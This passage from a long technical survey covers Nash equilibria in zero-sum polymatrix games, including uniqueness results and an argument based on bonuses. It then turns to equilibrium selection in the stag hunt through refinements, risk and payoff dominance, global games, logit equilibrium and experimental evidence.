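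In a small example, three players each choose A or B. If players 1 and 2 both play A, player 1 wins a point from player 2. In the same way, player 2 wins a point from player 3, and player 3 from player 1, when both of the pair play A. Nothing else earns or costs anything. If the players choose A with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, their expected payoffs are

p₁(p₂ − p₃), p₂(p₃ − p₁) and p₃(p₁ − p₂).

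Each bracket is the player's advantage from playing A instead of B. In equilibrium, a player with a positive advantage plays A and earns that advantage, and every other player earns 0. The payoffs add up to zero, so no advantage can be positive. The three advantages also add up to zero, so all of them are zero and p₁ = p₂ = p₃. Conversely, every profile with equal probabilities is an equilibrium.

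### One linear program for all the players

Cai and colleagues turn this reasoning into a linear program. Its unknowns are the mixed strategies of all the players and one number wᵢ for each player i. The program is to minimise

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

subject to the condition that wᵢ is at least what player i would earn from each action against the others' strategies.

Each wᵢ is then at least what player i earns. The players' earnings add up to zero, so the sum of the wᵢ can't be negative. It is zero exactly when no player could earn more by switching, so the strategies form an equilibrium. Since every finite game has an equilibrium, the minimum is zero, and the solutions of the program are exactly the equilibria. Cai and colleagues also prove this without Nash's theorem, using linear programming duality.

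The method depends on the pairwise structure. A player's payoff is a sum with one term for each opponent, so it is linear in the opponents' probabilities. In team games, payoffs contain products of different players' probabilities, which rule out linear programming.

The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so a zero-sum polymatrix game has either one equilibrium or a continuum of them, just as in the two-player case. The slower uniqueness test for two-player games also works here, with the sum of the wᵢ fixed at zero.

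The payoffs of all players together must add up to zero, but the payoffs in each contest need not. In an example from Cai and colleagues, several evaders each choose an exit, and every exit lies in the district of one inspector, who can watch only one exit. An inspector wins a unit for each evader caught, and an evader who gets away wins a unit. The total always equals the number of evaders, but the payoffs between one evader and one inspector add up to 1 if the chosen exit is in that inspector's district and 0 otherwise. The same payoffs result if each evader starts with one unit and hands it to the inspector who catches them, and every contest is then zero-sum apart from the starting units. Cai and colleagues prove that any zero-sum polymatrix game can be similarly rearranged so that the payoffs in each contest add up to a constant.

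They also give a fast way to check whether a polymatrix game is zero-sum. With 20 players and two actions each, there are more than a million outcomes. But when one player switches actions, the change in the total payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each opponent, so a computer can check the terms without listing the outcomes.

### What changes from one equilibrium to another

The cycle game has an equilibrium in which all three players choose A and another in which all three choose B. If players 1 and 2 play A from the first equilibrium and player 3 plays B from the second, player 2 loses a point to player 1 and would do better to play B. The equilibria are therefore not interchangeable. Cai and colleagues show the same failure with three players who play matching pennies in a cycle, a game with the same best replies.

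Payoffs can also differ between equilibria. In another of their examples, three players stand in a line and play matching pennies with their neighbours, but player 1 can only show heads. When a pair's coins match, player 1 wins a unit from player 2, or player 2 wins a unit from player 3. When the coins differ, the unit goes the other way.

In every equilibrium player 3 shows heads. Player 2 then earns 0 with either side, and can show tails with any probability t from 1/2 to 1. Player 1 earns 1 − 2t and player 3 earns 2t − 1, so player 2 can shift up to one unit from player 1 to player 3 without changing its own payoff, much as one player can in three-player Kuhn poker.

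The safest strategy for player 3 is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees an average of 0, but no equilibrium uses it. If player 3 tossed a fair coin, player 2 would always show tails to beat player 1, and player 3 would then do better by always showing heads. So here too, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee player 3 an average of 0.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions, and no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. This condition is weaker than the one for correlated equilibria. Cai and colleagues prove that in pairwise zero-sum games, if each player independently chose actions as often as the mediator recommends them, the result would be a Nash equilibrium. When the Nash equilibrium is unique, the mediator therefore can't change how often any player uses any action, but may still be able to correlate the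 players' choices. For example, if two pairs play matching pennies at separate tables, one player at each table can follow the same fair coin without giving anyone a reason to deviate.

### Strategies without limits

Bailey studied when a polymatrix game has exactly one equilibrium if players choose any real numbers instead of probabilities. Player i chooses kᵢ numbers, and the players choose K numbers in total. Player i's payoff is the product of player i's numbers with the combined effect of the other players' choices, minus a cost for each number. Bailey calls a game zero-sum if the contest between each pair of players is zero-sum.

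If any of player i's numbers had a non-zero net effect on that player's payoff, the player could gain by making it larger or smaller, without limit. In equilibrium, every net effect must therefore be zero. This gives a system of K linear equations in K unknowns,

Ax = b,

where x lists all the players' numbers, b lists the costs, and the matrix A contains the payoffs from all the contests. The equilibrium is unique exactly when A is invertible.

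Bailey then proves that in any class of games whose matrices are given by an analytic function on a connected open set of parameters, either no game has a unique equilibrium or almost every game does. Analytic functions, which include polynomials, have a convergent power series around every point. The determinant of A is then also analytic in the parameters, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. One game with a unique equilibrium is therefore enough to prove that almost every game in the class has one.

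Two conditions decide which case applies:

- No player may hold more than half the dimensions. Players have no contest with themselves, so the rows of A that belong to player i contain zeros in all of player i's own columns. If kᵢ is more than K/2, these rows have fewer than kᵢ possibly non-zero entries each. They are then linearly dependent, and A is not invertible.
- In a zero-sum game, K must also be even. The matrix of a zero-sum game is skew-symmetric, so transposing it reverses every sign. Transposing leaves the determinant unchanged, while reversing the signs of K rows multiplies it by (−1)ᴷ. If K is odd, the determinant equals its own negative and must be zero.

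The first condition is necessary and sufficient for general polymatrix games and for coordination games, in which both players in a contest receive the same payoff. For zero-sum games, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient. Bailey proves sufficiency by constructing one invertible matrix for each kind of game. When K is even, the construction pairs each of the first K/2 numbers with one of the last K/2. No player holds both numbers of a pair, because no player holds more than half of the numbers.

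When there are three players and one number describes each player's strategy, the determinant of their matrix has only two products that can be non-zero, one for each direction around the cycle. These products are equal in a coordination game, so they add up, but in a zero-sum game they have opposite signs and cancel.

### Why an odd dimension usually leaves no equilibrium

Bailey concludes that many zero-sum polymatrix games have multiple equilibria, and shows that gradient descent still leads to a single prediction in them. A game without a unique equilibrium may instead have none. When A is not invertible, the vectors Ax fill only a lower-dimensional subspace, so the system has no solution for almost every b. It has infinitely many solutions for the remaining b, including b = 0.

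The cycle game has three dimensions, because one probability describes each player's mixed strategy. If playing A has costs b₁, b₂ and b₃ and the probabilities may be any real numbers, the equilibrium conditions are

p₂ − p₃ = b₁, p₃ − p₁ = b₂ and p₁ − p₂ = b₃.

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so an equilibrium exists only if the costs do too. In that case there is a line of equilibria, because adding the same number to all three p's doesn't change the left-hand sides. Typical costs don't add up to zero, so some player always wants to move further.

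Bailey's positive result for coordination games also depends on having no limits on strategies. In the first section's coordination game, player 1's advantage from the first action is 3q − 1 when player 2 puts weight q on it. Without limits, the only equilibrium is for both players to put weight 1/3 on the first action. When the weights must be probabilities, the two pure equilibria appear as well, because players who want to go above 1 or below 0 can't. Almost every game of this type has one equilibrium without limits, but an open region of the same games has three when played with probabilities.

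### Adding small bonuses

Every zero-sum polymatrix game, whatever its dimension, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies because the set of mixed strategies is compact. The remaining question is whether a typical game has only one.

The closest published result seems to be by Hwang and Rey-Bellet. They prove that the equilibria of a many-player zero-sum-equivalent game form a convex set if, after conversion to a zero-sum game, each player's payoff is convex in the other players' strategies. Zero-sum polymatrix games meet this condition, but Hwang and Rey-Bellet conclude uniqueness only for two players. *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria* (Bich and Fixary, 2024) extends Wilson's theorem to large classes of games with polynomial payoffs. A theorem of that kind would prove generic uniqueness if it held for almost every zero-sum polymatrix game, since a finite convex set has at most one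 point. There seems to be no published proof for more than two players. The argument below is offered as original, although each of its steps is standard.

A zero-sum polymatrix game remains one if each player receives a small bonus, positive or negative, for each action, paid by another player whom they already face. The payment does not depend on what the payer does, so it does not affect the payer's choices. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* also uses bonuses. It starts with bonuses so large that every player chooses the action with the largest one, then follows the equilibrium as the bonuses shrink.

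Suppose that x is an equilibrium with bonuses b, and x′ is an equilibrium with bonuses b′. Write b·x for the sum of every bonus times the probability of its action. Let G(x′, x) be the total that the players would earn from their contests if each of them used their own part of x′ against the others' parts of x. By the rearrangement of Cai and colleagues, we can assume that each contest is zero-sum apart from constants that cancel. Three facts then hold:

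- With bonuses b, nobody gains by switching from x to x′. Adding this up over the players gives G(x′, x) + b·x′ ≤ b·x, because the contests pay zero in total when everybody uses x.
- With bonuses b′, nobody gains by switching from x′ to x, so G(x, x′) + b′·x ≤ b′·x′.
- G(x′, x) + G(x, x′) = 0. Whatever player 1 wins in the first total by using x′ against player 2's x, player 2 loses in the second by using x against player 1's x′.

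Adding the two inequalities gives

(b′ − b)·(x′ − x) ≥ 0.

So if only one bonus rises, the equilibrium probability of the action it rewards can't fall. Because the set of equilibria is convex, the action's equilibrium probabilities form an interval for each size of that bonus. As the bonus grows, these intervals move upwards and can share at most an endpoint. They all lie between 0 and 1, so at most countably many have positive length. For every other size of the bonus, all equilibria give the action the same probability.

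As with team games, parallel lines of this kind fill the space of bonuses, so almost every choice of bonuses determines all the probabilities and gives exactly one equilibrium. Therefore, almost every zero-sum polymatrix game in which each player has at least one opponent has exactly one equilibrium. The two-player case is the theorem of Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley.

The inequality makes the map from bonuses to equilibria monotone. The map is also maximal, meaning that no further pair of bonuses and strategies can be added without violating the inequality. Its inverse, which takes a profile to the bonuses that make it an equilibrium, is the sum of two maximal monotone maps, one from the contests and one from the limits on probabilities. The contests' part is continuous and defined everywhere, so the sum is maximal too. A map is maximal monotone exactly when its inverse is (*Metrically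 Regular Generalized Equations*, 2017). Petar Kenderov proved in 1974 that monotone maps are almost everywhere single-valued, a theorem that *Locally efficient monotone operators* extends. In finite dimensions, "almost everywhere" can be taken in the sense of measure, and a maximal monotone map is also differentiable almost everywhere (*Recent progress on Monotone Operator Theory*, 2012).

The contests' payoffs can all be whole numbers fixed by the rules, as in the cycle game, as long as the bonuses can take any value.

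### The cycle game with bonuses

In the cycle game, let players 1, 2 and 3 receive bonuses of 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02 for playing A. Their advantages from playing A are now

p₂ − p₃ + 0.1, p₃ − p₁ − 0.05 and p₁ − p₂ + 0.02.

These add up to 0.07, so at least one player strictly prefers A and always plays it. It can't be player 1, because player 2 would then always play B, player 3 would always play A, and player 1 would prefer B. It can't be player 2 either, because player 2 prefers A only if p₃ exceeds p₁ by more than 0.05. Then p₁ would be below 0.95, so player 3 would always play B and p₃ would be zero.

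So player 3 always plays A. Player 1 then prefers A if p₂ is above 0.9, and player 2 prefers A if p₁ is below 0.95. As in matching pennies, each has to keep the other indifferent, so the only equilibrium is (p₁, p₂, p₃) = (0.95, 0.9, 1). If the probabilities had no upper limit, player 3 would want to raise p₃ further, and the game would have no equilibrium.

The next table changes only player 3's bonus:

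| Player 3's bonus | Player 1 plays A | Player 2 plays A | Player 3 plays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 |
| −0.04 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 |
| −0.05 | p − 0.05 | p − 0.1 | p, from 0.1 to 1 |
| −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.1 |

Player 3's probability of playing A rises with the bonus, as the inequality requires, but in a single jump at −0.05, where the three bonuses sum to zero. When all the bonuses lie between −1 and 1, the game can have more than one equilibrium only if they sum to zero or one of them is zero. The game without bonuses meets both conditions.

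### Odd and even supports

In games played with probabilities, Bailey's conditions still apply to an equilibrium in which every player uses every action, because the limits on strategies don't matter there. For example, three players with two actions each can never have a unique equilibrium in which all of them mix. Bailey adds that a game with an even total dimension may still have an equilibrium whose support has an odd dimension, and concludes that non-uniqueness becomes "a more significant problem" when strategies have limits.

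Such games exist, but by the bonus argument they have measure zero. The conditions still hold for the supports in a unique equilibrium. A player who uses s actions contributes s − 1 dimensions. In a zero-sum polymatrix game with a unique equilibrium, the total number of dimensions is even, and no player contributes more than half of it.

The first step is to show that a unique equilibrium is quasi-strict, as it is with two players. Cai and colleagues note that solutions to the dual of their linear program are also equilibria. A linear program and its dual always have a pair of solutions that together satisfy strict complementarity. If there is only one equilibrium, both solutions are that equilibrium, and every unused action does strictly worse than the used ones. As with two players, if the matrix for the used actions were singular, we could then shift a little probability and reach another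 equilibrium. The matrix must therefore be invertible, and Bailey's two conditions follow.

In the cycle game with bonuses, players 1 and 2 have one dimension each and player 3 has none. If a game with three players and two actions each has a unique equilibrium, either two players mix or none does. With two players, the conditions reduce to the first of the three two-player checks, that the supports have equal size. The 3 × 2 game used to illustrate those checks has dimensions 2 and 1, so it fails both of Bailey's conditions. It still has only one equilibrium at t = 0.9, because the row player doesn't use row 3.

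The invertible matrix also makes the equilibrium regular, so it stays unique after any small enough change to the payoffs, even one that breaks the pairwise structure. No zero-sum polymatrix game behaves like Viossat's three-player game, in which a tiny change to the payoffs destroys uniqueness.

### Unique equilibria with unstable payoffs

A unique equilibrium in these games can still predict the players' earnings poorly, because a small change in payoffs can change those earnings a lot. In the line of three players with matching pennies, suppose player 1 pays player 2 a bonus of 0.04 for showing tails. Player 2 then always shows tails, player 3 always shows heads, and player 1 loses 1.04. If player 1 pays the same bonus for heads instead, player 3 shows heads with probability 0.99, player 2 tosses a fair coin, and player 1 loses 0.02 on average. Each game has one equilibrium, and their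 payoffs differ by at most 0.04. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a change could move the value by at most 0.04.

The theorem is more useful for two-player games with private information. Suppose two players each draw a card and then choose actions simultaneously, and one wins what the other loses. Hwang and Rey-Bellet describe how to treat each possible piece of private information as a separate player. Here, player 1 with a low card becomes one player and player 1 with a high card another, and each faces every version of player 2, with payoffs weighted by the probability of that deal. This is a zero-sum polymatrix game. If each action can have its own bonus for each card, then for almost all bonuses each card has only one equilibrium strategy. The three checks on the table of complete plans usually fail in such games, as they do in Kuhn poker.

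## Choosing one equilibrium when there are several

When a game has several equilibria, anyone who wants to predict or recommend one of them needs a rule for picking it. Game theorists have proposed many such rules, and they disagree even about a game as small as the stag hunt, which goes back to a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters separately decide whether to go after a stag, which takes two people to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone:

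| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a hunter expects the other to hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so hunting stag is a best response only if p is at least 3/4. The game has two strict equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4.

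### Discarding fragile equilibria

Refinements of Nash equilibrium are extra conditions that rule out unconvincing equilibria. Suppose two people each receive 1 if both sign a contract and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for neither to sign, because one signature alone achieves nothing. But if the other person might sign by mistake, however rarely, signing is better. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975) excludes such equilibria by requiring each player's strategy to remain a best reply when the others make some pattern of very rare mistakes in which every action is possible.

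Adding an action that nobody should ever use can make the bad equilibrium perfect again. Suppose each person can also tear up the contract. Both lose 9 if one signs and the other tears, 7 if one does nothing and the other tears, and 10 if both tear. If tearing by mistake is as likely as signing by mistake, doing nothing is the best reply to a partner who usually does nothing, so the equilibrium in which neither signs is perfect. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) requires mistakes that lose more to be far rarer than mistakes that lose less. When the other person does nothing, tearing loses 7 and signing loses nothing, so tearing by mistake must be much rarer than signing by mistake. Signing is then better than doing nothing, so the bad equilibrium is not proper.

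Proper equilibrium is useful for the exceptional zero-sum games with several equilibria. Van Damme notes that a two-player zero-sum game has essentially one proper equilibrium. In the earlier game where player 1 can take 1/2 instead of playing matching pennies, player 2 has a range of optimal plans, but only a fair coin toss is proper. If player 2 favoured heads, continuing and playing heads would be a smaller mistake for player 1 than continuing and playing tails, and therefore a likelier one, so player 2 would do better to plan tails.

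In almost every simultaneous-move game, all equilibria are regular, and therefore perfect and proper. Perfection and properness so matter mostly in games with several moves, where the rules force some payoffs to be equal.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that a solution should also take into account what earlier moves reveal. Suppose hunter 1 can stay at home for a sure payoff of 3.5, and hunter 2 sees whether hunter 1 turns up. In one equilibrium, hunter 1 stays at home because hunter 2 would hunt hare. But hunter 1 should never give up 3.5 to hunt a hare worth 3. If hunter 1 turns up, hunter 2 should therefore conclude that hunter 1 is hunting the stag and do the same, so hunter 1 should turn up. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

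Kohlberg and Mertens proposed stable sets, which are minimal closed sets of equilibria such that, for every pattern of rare mistakes, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set. Their definition allowed sets with no equilibrium consistent with backward induction, and Mertens later fixed this. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) derive Mertens's stable outcomes from axioms that aren't about robustness. A solution must include an equilibrium consistent with backward induction, and adding strategically irrelevant strategies or players must not change the solution. For almost all payoffs at a game's endings, any rule that meets these axioms selects only stable outcomes.

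None of these tests chooses between the two equilibria in the plain stag hunt. Hunting stag is the best reply if the other hunter hunts stag more than three quarters of the time, and hunting hare is the best reply if the other does so less than that. Both equilibria are strict, so rare mistakes don't change either player's best reply. According to van Damme, strict equilibria pass every test of this kind that anyone had proposed when he wrote.

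The index described earlier leads to the same result. A set of equilibria is hyperstable if it survives small payoff changes, even after duplicate strategies are added. Pahl and Pimienta (2025) prove in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* that in generic two-player games, the hyperstable sets are exactly the connected sets of equilibria with a non-zero index. In the stag hunt, both strict equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1, so all three are hyperstable. When staying at home is an option, the equilibria in which hunter 1 does so have a total index of 0, so they are not hyperstable.

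A condition due to Myerson and Josef Hofbauer removes the mixed equilibrium. They call an equilibrium sustainable if it can become the only one when we add or delete actions that are worse replies to it. Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020), in *On Sustainable Equilibria*, proved that in generic games the sustainable equilibria are those with index +1. But the same construction works for both strict equilibria of the stag hunt. Let the hunters also be able to fish, with these payoffs to the hunter choosing the row:

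| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare | Other fishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Fish** | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |

Fishing always beats hare, so nobody hunts hare. Once hare is ruled out, stag always beats fishing, so the only equilibrium is for both players to hunt stag. Suppose instead that fishing gives a payoff of 5 if the other player hunts stag and 1 otherwise, and that against a player who fishes, stag gives 0 and hare gives 2. Fishing then always beats stag. Once stag is ruled out, hare always beats fishing, so the only equilibrium is for both players to hunt hare.

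### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out to choose one equilibrium in every game, based only on the game's mathematical structure. They used two criteria that conflict in the stag hunt.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Both hunting stag pays 4 each against 3, so payoff dominance favours stag.

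Risk dominance compares what the players lose by deviating alone. At the stag equilibrium each loses 4 − 3 = 1, and at the hare equilibrium each loses 3 − 0 = 3. In a 2 × 2 game with two strict equilibria, the one with the larger product of losses risk-dominates the other. Since 3 × 3 exceeds 1 × 1, hare risk-dominates stag. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the best reply to an opponent who chooses each action with probability 1/2. Against that opponent, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3.

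For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten describe how undecided players might form their expectations. Each hunter assumes that the other assigns some probability to the stag equilibrium, and treats all values of that probability as equally likely. A hunter would hunt stag only if this probability exceeded 3/4, so each expects the other to hunt stag with probability 1/4. The best reply is to hunt hare, so both plan to do that. The procedure then gradually replaces the initial expectations with the players' actual plans. Since both hunters already plan to hunt hare, they end at the hare equilibrium.

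The two criteria use different information. Suppose each hunter also receives 2 whenever the other hunts hare. This bonus doesn't change either hunter's best replies or losses from deviating, so risk dominance still selects hare. But the hare equilibrium now gives each hunter 5, so payoff dominance switches from stag to hare. Risk dominance has a different weakness in larger games, where it can be cyclic, with each of several equilibria dominating the next.

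Payoff dominance can't rank equilibria when the players prefer different ones. Suppose two players each name one of three deals, worth (6, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 3), and receive nothing unless they name the same one. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects (3, 3) because its payoffs have the largest product, which is 9, compared with 8 for (4, 2) and 6 for (6, 1). John Nash had used the same product to solve bargaining problems.

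When the criteria conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance and chose stag, arguing that rational players can count on one another's collective rationality. Van Damme finds their arguments unconvincing and says that they admitted the weakness themselves in a postscript. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, instead measures each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses these incentives to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. The new theory does not compare payoffs between equilibria, so it drops payoff dominance, which had favoured stag.

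### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

A second argument for hare doesn't assume risk dominance. In a global game, nature draws the payoffs at random and each player observes them with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in 2 × 2 games, as the error shrinks to zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium, here hare.

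For example, suppose a hare is worth x instead of 3, where x is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5. Each hunter sees x with an independent error that is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1.

1. A hunter who sees more than 4 hunts hare, whatever the other does.
2. A hunter who sees just under 4 thinks the other is about as likely as not to have seen more than 4, and to be hunting hare. Stag is then worth about 2 at most, so hare is better. The exact calculation rules out stag for anyone who sees more than 3.85.
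3. Both hunters can work this out, which rules out stag above 3.73, and so on. After twelve rounds the cutoff is just below 3.
4. The cutoff keeps falling towards 2. There, a hunter gives the other even odds of being on either side, and stag and hare are both worth 2.

The same reasoning also works upward from hunters who see less than 0 and must hunt stag, and it rules out hare for everyone who sees less than 2. So each hunter hunts hare after seeing more than 2 and stag after seeing less. If x is 3, both hunt hare, even though both know that hunting stag together would give them both a higher payoff.

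The elimination cannot start if x can only lie between 1 and 3.5, because neither action is then ever dominant. The argument also fails if both hunters read the same public notice giving the value of x, because they are no longer uncertain about each other's information, and both equilibria return. When hunters have both private and public information, the outcome depends on how precise the private information is relative to the public. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this dependence among the main criticisms of the approach, since public information such as market prices can restore multiple equilibria.

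*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) gives a more general condition. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever the others play their part with probability at least p. The lowest such p is 3/4 for stag and 1/4 for hare. The belief potential of an information structure is the highest level of confidence at which beliefs at a few remote signals still spread to all the others, as in the steps above. If an equilibrium's lowest p is below the belief potential, it is the only equilibrium left. In the example the potential is 1/2, so the condition selects hare but not stag.

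With more players or actions, the selected equilibrium can depend on the exact shape of the errors, even when they are tiny. Global games and risk dominance can also select different equilibria. Suppose three hunters each get 4 if all of them hunt stag, while a hare is worth 1.4. Stag is risk-dominant by Van Damme's formulas, which require a hare to be worth less than about 1.53. In the global game, where payoffs are slightly uncertain, the hunters choose hare, because they choose stag only if a hare is worth less than 4/3.

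### Rules that give one answer by construction

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced logit equilibrium in 1995. Players choose better actions more often, but not always, and a number λ sets how sensitive they are to payoffs. In the stag hunt, a hunter who hunts stag with probability p against an opponent who does the same must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(4p − 3))).

At λ = 0 the hunters ignore payoffs and choose at random. For almost every game, McKelvey and Palfrey showed that following the equilibrium from there as λ grows leads to a single Nash equilibrium:

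| λ | Probability of hunting stag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.25% |

The path leads to the equilibrium in which both players hunt hare. Once λ exceeds about 3.6, the game also has logit equilibria in which both usually hunt stag, but the path never reaches them.

The answer depends on how we list the actions. Suppose there are four equally good ways to hunt stag, with a spear, a bow, a net or a trap, and that any two of them work together. Hunters who choose uniformly at random among these four actions and hunting hare go for stag with probability 4/5. This is above the 3/4 needed to make stag the better choice, so stag is better from the start and the path leads to stag.

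Another approach drops the requirement that players choose independently. The correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set, and exactly one of them has the highest entropy, meaning that it is as random as the equilibrium conditions allow. In 2007 Luis Ortiz, Robert Schapire and Sham Kakade proposed selecting that one. In the stag hunt, both hunters then go for stag 43% of the time and both for hare 28% of the time, while in the remaining 29% one hunts stag alone. The rule always selects a single equilibrium, but the hunters need a mediator to carry it out, and each expects a payoff of exactly 3, the same as from always hunting hare.

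A mediator with an objective could choose better. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) point out in *Extreme Equilibria* that any generic linear objective, such as a weighted sum of payoffs, has a unique best correlated equilibrium, which lies at a corner of the set of correlated equilibria. To maximise the hunters' total payoff, the mediator should tell both to hunt stag. But somebody has to choose the objective, and different objectives lead to different corners, including the one where both hunt hare.

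Rudov and colleagues also show that in a generic game, a Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise is never a corner of the set of correlated equilibria. For example, if three players with two actions each all randomise, all eight outcomes can occur. A corner gives positive probability to at most seven, because only six incentive conditions apply, two for each player. For any generic objective, some correlated equilibrium is therefore better than such a Nash equilibrium. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) leaves finding axioms for choosing among correlated equilibria to future research.

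### Whether payoffs can settle the choice

All these rules select an equilibrium from the payoffs, sometimes with assumed errors or an objective added. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate by using other information. He asked people to name heads or tails, trying to match a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads, so two of them picked at random would match about three times in four. Harsanyi and Selten's theory can't select heads, because swapping heads and tails leaves the payoffs unchanged. It has to select the equilibrium in which both players toss a coin, which produces a match only half the time. Schelling called solutions that stand out, as heads does here, focal points.

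Myerson's argument for sustainable equilibria is similar. As Govindan and colleagues describe it, when two people meet in a familiar game, they are guided by how others in their society have played it. In this view an equilibrium is a cultural norm, and either strict equilibrium of the stag hunt could be such a norm. The payoffs limit which norms can last, but we need to know the society's history to tell which one it has.

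Van Damme closes his survey with a more formal objection, published by Henk Norde and colleagues in 1996. If some players are certain to follow the recommended equilibrium, the rule should give the other players the same recommendation in the smaller game that remains. No rule that selects a single equilibrium in every game can meet this condition. Suppose a warden can leave bait that raises the value of a hare from 3 to 5. The warden gains 1 from leaving bait if both hunters go for stag and loses 1 otherwise.

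With bait, both hunters prefer hare, and the warden regrets leaving it. Without bait, the warden would want to add it if both hunted stag, or if each did so with probability 3/4. The only equilibrium is therefore no bait and both hunting hare. Without bait, the hunters are playing the original stag hunt, so the rule would have to select hare there. A different warden can reward stag hunters and gains by doing so when somebody hunts hare. With this warden, the only equilibrium is no reward and both hunting stag, so the rule would also have to select stag in the same stag hunt.

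Two recent results reach similar conclusions from other axioms. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) shows that the full set of Nash equilibria is the only solution that meets four conditions about dominance and consistent choice as games shrink or grow. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that every refinement breaks at least one of a short list of axioms. One of these axioms is that a profile selected in two games should also be selected when the players face an even chance of either game.

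Risk dominance violates this condition. Suppose that in two stag hunts, each hunter loses 3 by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium. The hunters lose 1 and 8 by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium in one game, and 8 and 1 in the other. Hare is risk dominant in both games because the product of the losses is 9 for hare and 8 for stag. If the hunters don't know which game they are in and consider both equally likely, each loses 4.5 on average by deviating from stag. Stag is then risk dominant, with a product of 20.25 against 9 for hare.

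These results show that any selection rule must violate some form of consistency. A rule may still predict behaviour well, and a forecaster might then accept the inconsistency.

Aumann argued in 1990 that talking beforehand may not help the hunters coordinate. In his version of the game, a hare hunter does better if the other hunts stag, so even someone who plans to hunt hare would promise to hunt stag. The promise therefore carries no information. In the stag hunt here, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A hare hunter gains nothing from a false promise, so the argument is much weaker.

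### What people do in stag hunts

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants in 90 sessions. The participants couldn't communicate and changed partners between rounds. In some of the games hare paid the same whatever the partner did, as it does here. After rescaling so that hunting stag together pays 4 and a hare pays 3, those games differ only in what a lone stag hunter gets:

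| Lone stag hunter gets | Stag pays if its probability is at least | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 | Range across sessions, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 33% | 90% | 100% | one session |
| 2 | 50% | 69% | 90% | 70–100% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 73% | 53% | 36–69% |
| 0 | 75% | 60% | 56% | 0–100% |
| −1 | 80% | 41% | 13% | 0–50% |

The fourth row is this section's stag hunt, which 110 people played in eight sessions. Payoff dominance predicts that everyone will hunt stag, and risk dominance predicts that nobody will. About half did in round 8, but the share ranged from everybody in at least one session to nobody in at least one other. Separate groups had settled on opposite equilibria even though the payoffs were the same.

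People still hunt stag less often the more a lone stag hunter stands to lose, and the effect grows with experience. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the range of beliefs that make stag worthwhile predicts behaviour better than either kind of dominance. Some of the experiments paid participants in lottery tickets, which is meant to remove the effect of risk aversion, but this made no consistent difference. In a new experiment, participants who played sixteen stag hunts at once hunted stag less often at intermediate risks than participants in the earlier experiments, so the setting also affects behaviour.

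People do not always follow payoff dominance and risk dominance, even when both criteria select the same equilibrium. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, only half the participants in a 2 × 2 coordination game chose the action belonging to that equilibrium.

Benjamin Brooks, Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey ran a repeated stag hunt with high-caste and low-caste men in India. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014), high-caste men were significantly less likely to coordinate on stag. After a loss from hunting stag alone, they were also 29 percentage points less likely than low-caste men to keep trying for stag. Brooks and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two groups interpret that loss, and the payoff table doesn't include those differences.

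Experience in one game may have little effect on which equilibrium people choose in another. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, had anonymous, randomly matched participants play a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any single round by not cooperating. Groups that had learned to cooperate in the stag hunt did not carry this over to the prisoner's dilemma, although repetition made cooperation possible there too. Failure to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma did not carry over to the stag hunt either.

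## Which equilibrium learning algorithms reach

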